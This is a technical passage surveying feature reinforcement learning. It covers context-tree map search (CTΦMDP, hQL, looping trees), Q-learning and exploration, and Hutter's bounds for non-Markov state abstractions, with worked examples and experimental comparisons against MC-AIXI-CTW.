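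The last two rules save time, but they also leave a split in the tree even if a later split makes it redundant.

The search is also limited to Markov trees, in which the current state, the next action and the next observation together determine the next state. Ignoring actions, the tree with states 0, 11, 001 and 101 (latest observation last) is not Markov. If the agent is in state 0 and observes a 1, the next state is 001 or 101, depending on the observation before the 0, which state 0 does not record. Splitting state 0 into 00 and 10 makes the tree Markov. The search restores this property after every split or merge, so one useful split can force several others that serve only to determine the next state.

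### Stressing the rewards and softening the penalty

Nguyen and colleagues also changed the cost, by giving the states and rewards different weights:

$$\mathrm{Cost}_{\alpha,\beta}=\alpha\,\mathrm{CL}_\beta(s_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CL}_\beta(r_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n},a_{1:n}).$$

The subscript β means that the penalty for each free frequency, $\tfrac12\log n$, is multiplied by β. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the ranking is the same as under the original cost without the penalty for the map. They set both weights to 0.1 in all their experiments.

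A small α can correct one mistake caused by the original cost. In the earlier example, an agent that had named the sides of a coin at random for 1,000 steps preferred the useless one-state map, with a cost of 1,009 bits, to the map that remembers the coin, with a cost of 1,044. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, the one-state map has a cost of about 908 and the other map about 127, so the agent chooses the map that remembers the coin. But a small α does not help with the irrelevant lamp, because the choice between the two maps still depends on the state code.

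Nguyen and colleagues claim that both weights stop mattering when the history is very long. This is plausible for β if there are finitely many candidates, because the penalty grows only logarithmically whatever its weight, but it is not true of α in general. In the coin example, α = 0.1 favours the larger map by a margin that grows in proportion to the length of the history, while α = 0.5 continues to favour the smaller one.

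A small β lets the agent recognise a useful distinction from less data, but also makes it see patterns in noise. Suppose the tree keeps the latest flip of a fair coin, and the rewards are randomly 0 or 1, independently of the coin. Remembering one more flip is useless, but the larger tree has more frequencies to fit to chance patterns. For 5,000 steps and α = 0.1, a standard approximation gives the larger tree the lower cost in about 4 histories in a million with β = 1, but in 58% of histories with β = 0.1. In those histories, the search would never undo the split that added the extra flip.

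A split based on noise divides the agent's experience between more states without improving its decisions, so it slows learning. To detect one, a builder can score the tree with and without the split on experience that the search did not use. If encoding the rewards in that data takes no fewer bits with the split, the distinction was probably noise. Another sign is a tree that keeps growing while the agent's reward stays the same.

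### Solving the MDP and exploring

Solving the estimated MDP means going through all its states repeatedly, which takes too long to do after every action. Once the agent has its first values, it therefore switches to Q-learning. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, it makes one correction:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\,\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big].$$

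The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate and the old value. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.01, the discount γ is 0.99, the old value is 5, the reward is 1 and the best value in the next state is 6. The new estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so the value rises by 1% of the difference, to about 5.02.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never discover that another is better. Hutter's example is a doctor whose first patient recovered with treatment A and whose second died with treatment B. If the doctor always chooses the treatment that has worked best so far, he will never try B again, even if the second patient was just unlucky.

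Optimistic starting values prevent this. If $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, no discounted total can exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that starts every value at this level will lower its estimate for whatever it tries, and so will turn to actions it has not tried. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the rewards in a similar way, by averaging the rewards observed for each state and action with one imaginary reward of $R_{\max}$. In Tiger, where $R_{\max}$ is 10, opening a door once and meeting the tiger gives an estimate of $(10-100)/2=-45$ instead of −100.

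Hutter proposed adding an imaginary state that the agent can never leave and that gives a far larger reward than any real state. The agent's model counts one imaginary transition to this state for every state and action, so an action tried $m$ times in a state has an estimated probability of $1/(m+1)$ of leading there. This probability is 1 for an untried action and 1% after 99 tries. The agent therefore plans routes to the parts of the environment it knows least. In an MDP, the number of poor actions such an agent takes grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions and with $1/(1-\gamma)$.

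That guarantee assumes that the states form an MDP. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) analyses an optimistic agent that treats groups of an MDP's states as single states. If the states in each group have the same rewards and the same transitions between groups, and the agent knows the rewards, the standard guarantees hold, with the number of groups replacing the number of states. Otherwise the error in the grouping adds a further loss, which no agent can avoid in the worst case. Optimism makes the agent explore the groups but does not help it distinguish the states within them.

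### When the history misleads the search

The first map depends entirely on the random actions. Suppose an agent with four possible actions gets its only reward after ten particular actions in a row. The probability that this sequence occurs within 5,000 random steps is less than 0.5%. If it never occurs, all the recorded rewards are zero, every map predicts them perfectly, and the one-state map has the lowest cost. As Daswani explains in his thesis, *Generic Reinforcement Learning Beyond Small MDPs*, an agent in a large environment must explore systematically to find a good representation, but it needs a good representation to explore systematically.

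A builder should therefore be suspicious of a small map if the rewards in the history hardly vary. Scoring the map again on data that the new policy has collected also helps. If the rewards now take many more bits per step to encode, the map fitted only the agent's earlier behaviour.

Data from a good policy can also mislead the search. Suppose the agent in the coin example has learned from its 1,000 random guesses and from then on always names the right side. If it searches again with α = 0.1, the larger map still has the lower cost at first. But after about 33,000 correct guesses, the one-state map has the lower cost again, because mistakes are then so rare that the coin hardly helps to predict the rewards. An agent that adopted this map would go back to guessing. It can avoid this by continuing to choose more than about 3% of its actions at random.

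### The experiments of 2011

Nguyen and colleagues compared their agent with MC-AIXI-CTW, U-Tree and Active-LZ on four of the tasks that Veness and colleagues had used. They used the same settings throughout, including a discount of 0.999999 and a learning rate of 0.01, which they say they did not fine-tune. At several points, they stopped learning and averaged the reward over 5,000 actions and ten runs. They present the results as learning curves without error bars.

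| Task | States in the tree | Compared with MC-AIXI-CTW | U-Tree | Active-LZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 34 | both optimal after 5,000 steps | also optimal | not optimal after 50,000 steps |
| Tiger | 39 | equal from 10,000 steps | positive reward only after 50,000 steps | far worse |
| Cheese Maze | 43 | slightly worse at 5,000 steps, equal from 10,000 | worse | worse |
| Kuhn poker | 89 | comparable | loses money | loses money |

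In the Cheese Maze, the tree first splits on the current observation. Two of the six observations occur in several places, so for these the tree also splits on the last action and, in some cases, on the observation before that. These splits are enough to determine the agent's location.

CTΦMDP finished in minutes, while MC-AIXI-CTW took hours. CTΦMDP makes one Q-learning correction per step, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW simulates hundreds or thousands of futures before every action. MC-AIXI-CTW also used more memory, because its trees grow with the length of the run. Nguyen and colleagues concede that MC-AIXI-CTW is the more principled method and claim comparable results only for problems that need a short memory.

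They attribute U-Tree's weaker results to its test for splitting a state, which looks at one node at a time, whereas the cost measures the whole tree. Active-LZ learns slowly because it uses complete trees, which distinguish far more histories than necessary. *Universal reinforcement learning* proves that Active-LZ's average cost converges to the optimum if the future depends only on some fixed number of recent actions and observations, but the experiments show that this can take too long to be useful.

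Nguyen and colleagues report that on Tiger, MC-AIXI-CTW, U-Tree and their own agent all ended with the same "optimal" policy, which is to listen twice, listen once more if the reports disagree, and then follow the majority. But a two-to-one majority leaves a 15% chance of meeting the tiger. This policy earns only about 0.33 per step, while listening until one side is two reports ahead earns 1.08. If the description is accurate, the agents tied at less than a third of the possible reward.

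### Finding the best tree without a random search

A random search may miss the best tree, or even every good one. *Context Tree Maximizing* (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) therefore replaced it with an exact calculation. Context tree maximising uses the same tree of counts as context tree weighting, but at each node it keeps the larger of the values for stopping there and for splitting, instead of averaging them. In the earlier example with the string 01010, these values were 3/256 and 18/256, so the method would split. One pass from the leaves to the root finds the best of all the trees.

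This is possible because the new agent, CTMRL, scores a tree by how well it predicts the next percept, so each node's contribution depends only on its own counts. After choosing the tree, the agent uses Q-learning as before. On six tasks, including Pac-Man, it found policies as good as those of MC-AIXI-CTW in about a tenth of the time.

In the Pac-Man task, however, the trees used so much memory that the agent discarded them at the start of every learning loop and built new ones from only the latest experience. Daswani and colleagues report that the agent needed 100 million steps as a result. Messias and Whiteson, in *Dynamic-Depth Context Tree Weighting*, later addressed the memory problem with a tree of limited size that can still grow deep where depth is useful. They also point out that such methods are sensitive to sensor noise, which can make the same situation look like many different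 histories.

### Loops for events far in the past

In the T-maze, a signal at the start of a corridor indicates whether to turn left or right at the far end. If the corridor is 50 steps long, an ordinary tree has to split about 50 times along one branch before it reaches the signal. None of the earlier splits improves the predictions, so each one increases the code length. Even if the search always proposed the right split and each one added only 1 bit, Hutter's rule would accept 49 of them in a row with a probability of $2^{-49}$, or about one in $5.6\times10^{14}$. The search is stuck at a local minimum, a map that no single change improves although a much better one exists.

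A builder can test whether the search gets stuck by starting it from several trees. If the final costs differ, at least some of the searches got stuck, but matching costs don't rule this out, because the searches may all have stopped at the same poor map, as they probably would in the T-maze.

*Feature Reinforcement Learning using Looping Suffix Trees* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) changed the class of maps instead. In a looping tree, a branch can lead back to an earlier node. A loop on the corridor observation skips that observation and moves one step further back in the history, so a small tree can find the signal however long the corridor is. *Looping Suffix Tree-Based Inference of Partially Observable Hidden State* had already shown that such a tree can always capture the hidden state in a deterministic environment.

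On tasks that need only a short memory, the agent with looping trees matched CTΦMDP. In the T-maze, it did better than methods based on LSTM networks. Bakker had used such networks to solve the same kind of task in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*. The loops work well in the T-maze because the agent can ignore everything between the signal and the turn.

### Choosing a map by its action values

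In 2013, Daswani and colleagues replaced the code-length cost with one based on Q-learning. For each candidate map, the agent runs Q-learning over the stored history and adds up the squared corrections:

$$\mathrm{Cost}_{QL}(\Phi)=\min_{Q}\,\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Delta_t^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\,|S||A|\log n.$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the bracket in the Q-learning rule, and $|S||A|$ is the number of action values. Minimizing this cost leaves out details such as the lamp, because remembering them adds states without making the values more accurate. For 1,000 random guesses about the coin and β = 1, the cost is about 135 for the one-state map and about 20 for the useful map. But if all the guesses were right, both maps would predict the values perfectly and the one-state map would have the lower cost, so the agent still has to explore.

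The penalty weight β is harder to set than before. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the squared errors by 100 but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the right β depends on the units of reward. Daswani and colleagues used 0.02 for the Cheese Maze and 1.5 for Tiger, whose largest loss is ten times that of the Cheese Maze. They suspected the best value also depends on how random the environment is. They found their settings by first running the algorithm briefly on each task, which an agent in an unknown environment cannot do.

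Their agent, hQL, learned the Cheese Maze faster than CTΦMDP and needed only 16 states. In Tiger, the two did about equally well, and both chose trees with seven states, which store at most the last two observations. The "optimal" policy that Daswani and colleagues plotted for comparison opens a door as soon as the last two reports agree. It earns about 0.67 per step, again less than is possible, because it opens a door after the reports left, right, right, when right has only one more report than left. A seven-state tree cannot distinguish this case from one in which the first two reports agree.

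The agent's reward sometimes dropped suddenly after it changed its map, because it did not yet have good values for the new states. A short drop is harmless, but if the reward does not recover, the new map is probably worse than the old one.

For larger tasks, Daswani and colleagues replaced separate states with simple features, such as whether a certain bit was 1 three observations ago. Their agent estimates each value as a weighted sum of these features, and the search adds or removes one feature at a time. The table compares this version with MC-AIXI-CTW on the Pac-Man task.

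| Agent | Processor cores | Memory | Hours | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hQL with features | 1 | 0.4 GB | 17.5 | 350,000 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW, 48 bits of history | 8 | 14.5 GB | 49.5 | 350,000 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW, 96 bits of history | 8 | 32 GB | 60 | 100,000 |

The last run ran out of memory, so the comparison of rewards uses the 48-bit version, which also planned only two steps ahead instead of the original four. Daswani and colleagues argue that a shorter memory may even help in this game. They called the rewards comparable, but wrote in their 2014 review that hQL outperformed MC-AIXI-CTW. With a single run of each agent, the evidence supports a large saving in computation but not a claim of better play.

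They next worked on Atari games. The 2014 review describes an agent that learns from an expert, a search program with access to the game's simulator. The expert sometimes makes mistakes on purpose, because perfect games don't show what happens after a bad move. In his thesis, Daswani gave the agent the true action values during training, so that it could learn a representation without having to explore. He writes that two problems remained, the random search and the need to store the whole history in order to score new maps.

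### Work since 2025

The agent AIQI-CTW from *A Model-Free Universal AI* averages over all context trees, so unlike hQL it doesn't have to search over maps and cannot get stuck at a poor one. However, it lacks the small set of states that lets Q-learning run with so little computation.

*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews other ways to compress the history, including fixed windows of recent observations, finite-state controllers and recurrent neural networks. It finds that most of them either fix the class of representations in advance or offer only limited guarantees about the reward. Both criticisms also apply to the agents described here, which search only the class of maps their builder chose.

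*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) considers environments in which the agent sees the full state but the reward depends on earlier states, as when a robot must visit several places in order. A small automaton, whose state changes as the agent moves, can record how much of the task is done. Pairing the environment state with the automaton state gives an MDP, so standard methods such as Q-learning apply.

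The paper also identifies a drawback of adding memory in this way. A robot with 100 possible positions and an 8-state automaton has 800 combined states. If the robot treats these as unrelated, it has to learn how its movements work separately for each automaton state, even though they do not depend on the task's progress. A context tree has the same problem whenever it splits a state to predict rewards better, because the agent must then relearn everything that the two new states have in common.

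## Summaries that are not Markov but still give good policies

Most searches for a feature map so far have looked for states that behave at least roughly like an MDP. This can take many states, because each state has to predict the next one as well as the reward. In 2014, Hutter proved that a good policy doesn't require even an approximate MDP. If all the histories in each state have nearly the same optimal action values, the agent can treat the states as an MDP and still find a policy that is nearly optimal in the real environment.

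### Two states instead of four

Hutter illustrates this with an environment that has four observations and only one action, so only the values matter. The table gives the numbers for a discount of 0.9, with the observations renamed A to D.

| Observation | Next observation | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B or C, equally likely | 0.237 | 4.74 |
| C | B | 0 | 4.74 |
| B | A or D, equally likely | 0.763 | 5.26 |
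| D | A | 1 | 5.26 |

Suppose the agent merges A and C into a "low" state, and B and D into a "high" one. These states are not Markov, because after A the next state is low half of the time, while after C it is always high. But A and C have the same value, because the chance of staying low reduces A's future rewards by 0.237, and A's immediate reward is larger than C's by the same amount.

An agent that sees only the two states would count how often each state follows itself or the other. A occurs twice as often as C, so the agent finds that low follows low a third of the time, with an average reward of 0.158. Solving the Bellman equations with these averages gives the correct values, 4.74 and 5.26. Any other mixture of A and C would give the same values.

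With enough data, the code-length criterion would select four states over this two-state summary, even though the extra states do not change any value. Coding the states and rewards takes about 1.58 bits per step with two states and 0.67 with four.

### The stand-in MDP and its error bound

For a general environment, Hutter's construction has four steps.

1. Group the histories with a feature map Φ, so that histories in the same state have nearly equal optimal action values.
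2. Build a stand-in MDP on these states by averaging the real transitions and rewards.
3. Solve the Bellman equations for the stand-in MDP.
4. After each real history $h$, take the action that is best in the state $\Phi(h)$.

Write $P_\Phi(s',r'\mid h,a)$ for the real probability that action $a$ after history $h$ leads to state $s'$ with reward $r'$. The stand-in MDP is

$$p(s',r'\mid s,a)=\sum_{h:\,\Phi(h)=s}B(h\mid s,a)\,P_\Phi(s',r'\mid h,a).$$

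The weights $B$ are nonnegative and sum to 1 for each state and action. The agent does not need to choose them. It counts how often each next state and reward follow each state and action, and these frequencies approach an average of this form if the law of large numbers applies and every state-action pair keeps occurring often enough.

Let $Q^*(h,a)$ be the optimal value of action $a$ after history $h$. These values are plain discounted sums of rewards between 0 and 1, so they can be as high as $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose that for every action, the values $Q^*(h,a)$ within each state differ by at most ε. Hutter's theorem then states that, whatever the weights $B$,

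- the stand-in MDP's optimal action values are within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones,
- the resulting policy loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ compared with the optimal policy, after any history.

With $\gamma=0.9$, the highest possible value is 10. If ε is 0.005, the action values are off by at most 0.05 and the policy's value is at most 1 below optimal. If ε is 0, the policy is optimal. These results hold even if the environment changes over time, contains traps or has infinitely many hidden states.

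To see why this works, let $\delta$ be the largest error in the stand-in MDP's action values. Its state values are then off by at most $\delta$. The stand-in MDP averages real transitions, so its value for an action differs from the average of that action's true values over the histories in the state only because of errors in the next state's value. Discounting reduces this difference to at most $\gamma\delta$. By assumption, the average is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value after each of these histories. So $\delta \le \gamma\delta+\varepsilon$, which gives $\delta \le \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

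The agent may underestimate the value of the best action by up to δ and overestimate the value of another by up to δ, so it loses at most 2δ in a single choice. It may lose this much at every step, which multiplies the bound by another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The argument does not use the Markov property. Histories in the same state may lead to entirely different states, as long as their action values agree.

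*Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends such guarantees to maps that also merge actions, and allows policies that choose at random.

### How many states are enough

One map that meets the condition rounds each optimal action value down to a multiple of ε and uses the list of rounded values as the state. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.005$, each action value has 2,001 possible levels, so four actions give about $1.6\times10^{13}$ states. In general, if the policy may lose at most $\varepsilon'$, the number of states need not exceed

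$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|A|},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions.

This bound does not depend on the size or complexity of the environment. A robot with a sharper camera needs more states to predict its next image, but not necessarily more to choose well, since a state only has to record how good each action is. However, the bound applies only to the number of states, not to the work of assigning a history to its state. The map from histories to states may be as complicated as the environment.

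The bound grows exponentially with the number of actions, so it is enormous for most agents. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon'=1$, it is 9 million for two actions and more than $10^{3{,}560}$ for 1,024 actions.

*Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed and Hutter, 2020) avoids this growth by breaking each action into a series of binary decisions. With 1,024 actions, the agent makes ten decisions, each halving the set of remaining actions. After each of the first nine, it receives a reward of 0 and sees the last observation again. After the tenth, the environment carries out the selected action. Each decision has a discount factor of $\gamma^{1/10}$, or about 0.9895 for $\gamma=0.9$, so that the ten together discount by $\gamma$.

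Each state now needs only two action values instead of 1,024. The agent has to plan ten times as many steps ahead, so its values must be more precise, but this increases the number of states far less than the extra actions did. With $d$ binary decisions per action, the bound becomes

$$\frac{4\,(d+1-\gamma)^6}{\gamma^2\varepsilon'^2(1-\gamma)^6},$$

or about $5\times10^{12}$ for 1,024 actions. A policy that is close enough to optimal in the binary version is also nearly optimal in the original environment. The decisions made so far towards an action are part of the history, so the map has to summarise them too.

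### Where coarser groupings fail

Grouping histories only by the value of their best action would take far fewer states, but the agent may then be unable to choose well. In the earlier example where an agent sees a coin and has to name the side, the best action has the same value whether the coin shows heads or tails, so grouping by value merges the two cases and the agent can only guess.

Grouping histories by their best action needs only one state per action and still allows the optimal policy. However, the planner may not find that policy. Hutter shows this with an environment that has two observations and two actions. The discount is 0, so only the next reward matters.

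| Action | Reward after seeing 0 | Reward after seeing 1 | Next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/6 | 1 | always 0 |
| β | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

Action α is better after either observation, so this rule puts both in one state. But an agent that keeps taking α nearly always observes 0 and gets an average reward of 1/6, while one that keeps taking β observes 1 half the time and averages 1/4. The planner therefore chooses β, the worse action. A treatment can look bad for the same reason if doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients. Hutter states that such examples exist for every discount. This error cannot happen if each action has the same value after every history in a state, because then it doesn't matter which histories the data for each action came from.

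Hutter also considered grouping histories that have the same best action and nearly the same value. If the values are exactly equal, the stand-in MDP gives the optimal policy. He left open whether the loss stays small when the values are only nearly equal. *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (Majeed and Hutter, 2021) reports that Leike soon found a counterexample.

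This can go wrong even in a simple case, again with a discount of 0. After one history, α is worth 0.50 and β is worth 0. After another, α is worth 0.51 and β is worth 0.505. The rule merges the two histories because α is the best action after both and its values differ by only 0.01. If the agent has tried α only after the first history and β only after the second, β looks better, with 0.505 against 0.50. The agent then takes β after both histories and earns nothing after the first.

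Majeed and Hutter fix this by merging histories only if they also have the same set of nearly best actions. In this case β is nearly best after one history but not after the other, so the two histories stay separate. The table compares the resulting bounds for $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon'=1$, with the 2021 bounds converted to the same measure of loss.

| Actions | Grouping by all action values | The same, with binary decisions | Grouping by value, best action and nearly best actions | The same, with binary decisions |
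|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8\times10^{13}$ | $4\times10^{8}$ | 118,000 | 165,000 |
| 16 | $4\times10^{55}$ | $2\times10^{10}$ | $2\times10^{9}$ | 1.2 million |
| 1,024 | over $10^{3{,}560}$ | $5\times10^{12}$ | $3\times10^{314}$ | 18 million |

The bounds still grow quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an allowed loss of 1% of the maximum possible value, the last entry becomes 16 billion. Majeed and Hutter warned in 2020 that their bound was huge for any reasonable discount and accuracy. The 2021 bound is much smaller, but nobody has shown that it is the best possible.

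### Q-learning without the Markov property

An agent can also learn action values directly with Q-learning, without estimating a stand-in MDP. In 2018, Majeed and Hutter proved in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes* that this works for some summaries that are not Markov. Q-learning converges to the optimal action values with probability 1 if

- all histories in a state have exactly the same optimal action values,
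- the agent can reach every state from every other, whatever policy it follows,
- the rewards are bounded,
- the agent keeps trying every action in every state, with a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable speed, such as $1/n$ on the $n$th try.

In an MDP, each correction moves the estimates, on average, towards the same target. Without the Markov property, the average correction depends on the full history, so the target could keep changing. But if all histories summarised by the same state have the same optimal values, those values satisfy the Bellman equations for every history. The average corrections then all move the estimates towards those values, and each reduces the remaining error by the same factor.

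One of Majeed and Hutter's tests has infinitely many hidden states. The agent enters one of two keys, and the environment accepts the right one with probability $p$, which equals the share of keys it has accepted so far, but is at least 1%. The agent's state records only whether the environment has rejected zero, one, or at least two keys since it last accepted one. After an acceptance, the right key earns a reward of $3-\gamma-2\gamma p$. The next state is worth 3 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise, so the total value is always 3, even though $p$ keeps changing. In simulations averaged over 50 runs, Q-learning found the correct values.

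In both this example and the one with four observations, the rewards exactly cancel the effect of the hidden details, which will rarely happen outside constructed examples. Majeed and Hutter also call equal values a necessary condition, but this is true only in the sense that a table with one entry per state and action cannot store different values for histories that map to the same state. Q-learning might still converge to other values that lead to a good policy. Majeed and Hutter left open what happens when the values are only nearly equal.

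Later work guarantees convergence without requiring equal values, but the limit need not be optimal. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) proves such a result for environments whose long-run averages converge. It also cites a result that, when states consist of the last few observations, the limit is nearly optimal if the agent's beliefs about the hidden state gradually stop depending on its initial beliefs.

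### Finding a map without knowing the values

All these maps depend on the optimal action values, and an agent that knew those values could take the best action without the map. As Hutter points out, the theorem is useful only if a learning method can find a suitable map without knowing those values.

Solving the stand-in MDP is not enough to tell whether its map is good, because the Bellman equations have a solution even if the map assigns every history to the same state. Hutter therefore proposes comparing maps. Any two maps can be combined into a finer one whose state is the pair of their states. If the finer map leads to the same values and policy as one of the originals, that original loses nothing compared with the pair. If the values differ, the original has merged histories that it should have kept apart.

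With unlimited data, this test works whenever the candidates include a correct map. The correct map passes every comparison because combining it with any other map gives another correct map. A wrong map fails when the agent combines it with the correct one. Among the maps that pass, the agent picks the one with the fewest states.

This test would avoid both mistakes that the code-length criterion made in the earlier examples. Adding the irrelevant lamp to the state doesn't change any action value, so the agent leaves it out. In the coin-naming task, the one-state map gives each answer a value of 1/2 when the discount is 0. Once the agent adds the coin to the state, the right answer is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so the one-state map fails the test.

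With limited data, the agent has to decide whether a difference in estimated values is real or due to chance. Combining maps makes this harder, because two maps with 1,000 states each can produce a million pairs, most of which the agent will rarely visit. The agent also needs to explore well and search efficiently through the candidates, and Hutter only sketches how to do this.

Hutter suggested adapting a family of algorithms that Maillard, Munos and Ryabko began in 2011. These algorithms choose among many maps while the agent acts, and they assume at least one map gives an MDP. After $n$ steps, their total loss is of order $n^{1/2}$ to $n^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors, depending on the algorithm. He expected that a stand-in MDP could replace the true one, but the proofs would need changes because they rely on independent samples and use average reward instead of discounted reward.

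Daswani and colleagues built an agent, hQL, that already chooses its map by how well the map fits the action values. However, Hutter's theorem does not guarantee that the best-scoring map groups histories correctly.

### Approximate information states

An agent can never observe the optimal values, but it can check its predictions of the next reward and state, so it is useful to define a good summary by how well it predicts them. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) calls a summary sufficient if planning with it amounts to solving an ordinary MDP. It notes that the history must include past rewards or costs if the agent receives them, because they can contain information about the hidden state.

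An approximate information state only has to come close to being sufficient. Suppose that, for every history and action, the summary predicts the expected reward to within ε and the probability of any set of next summaries to within δ. The argument behind Hutter's theorem then limits the error in the action values to

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon+\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and both errors at 0.001, the action values are off by at most 0.1.

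This condition is stricter than Hutter's. In the example with four observations, the low state stays low with probability 1/2 after A and 0 after C, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 1/4 for one of them. The bound then exceeds the highest possible value, so it guarantees nothing, although the stand-in MDP's values are exactly right. But an agent can train a summary to reduce its prediction errors. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2023) uses approximate information states to analyse agents that compress the history with a recurrent neural network, whose states are generally not Markov.

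If the environment has a known model with a hidden state, a summary can also be built from the agent's beliefs about that state. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) defines an approximate belief that uses only the last $L$ observations and actions, together with a fixed guess about the hidden state before them. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) merges situations in which the agent's beliefs differ by at most ε, because exactly equal beliefs are rare in a random environment. It then averages the transitions and rewards in each group, as in Hutter's stand-in MDP. Checking whether beliefs are similar is easier than checking whether optimal values are, but the same action can be best under very different beliefs, so this approach may keep more states than necessary.

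A summary can be smaller if it only has to work for one kind of agent. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) merges histories that agents with limited memory and a limited horizon cannot tell apart. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) learns a summary for an agent whose decisions come from a language model with a fixed policy, so the summary can leave out distinctions that don't matter under that policy, even if a better policy would need them. Hutter has a corresponding theorem for fixed policies. If a policy takes the same action and has nearly the same action values for all histories in each state, the stand-in MDP gives nearly correct values for that policy.

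*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for using very few states, even when this makes predictions less accurate, because the agent may then be able to apply what it has learned to larger and more complex tasks. Hutter's bound doesn't measure this benefit, because it compares the policy with the optimal one in a single environment.
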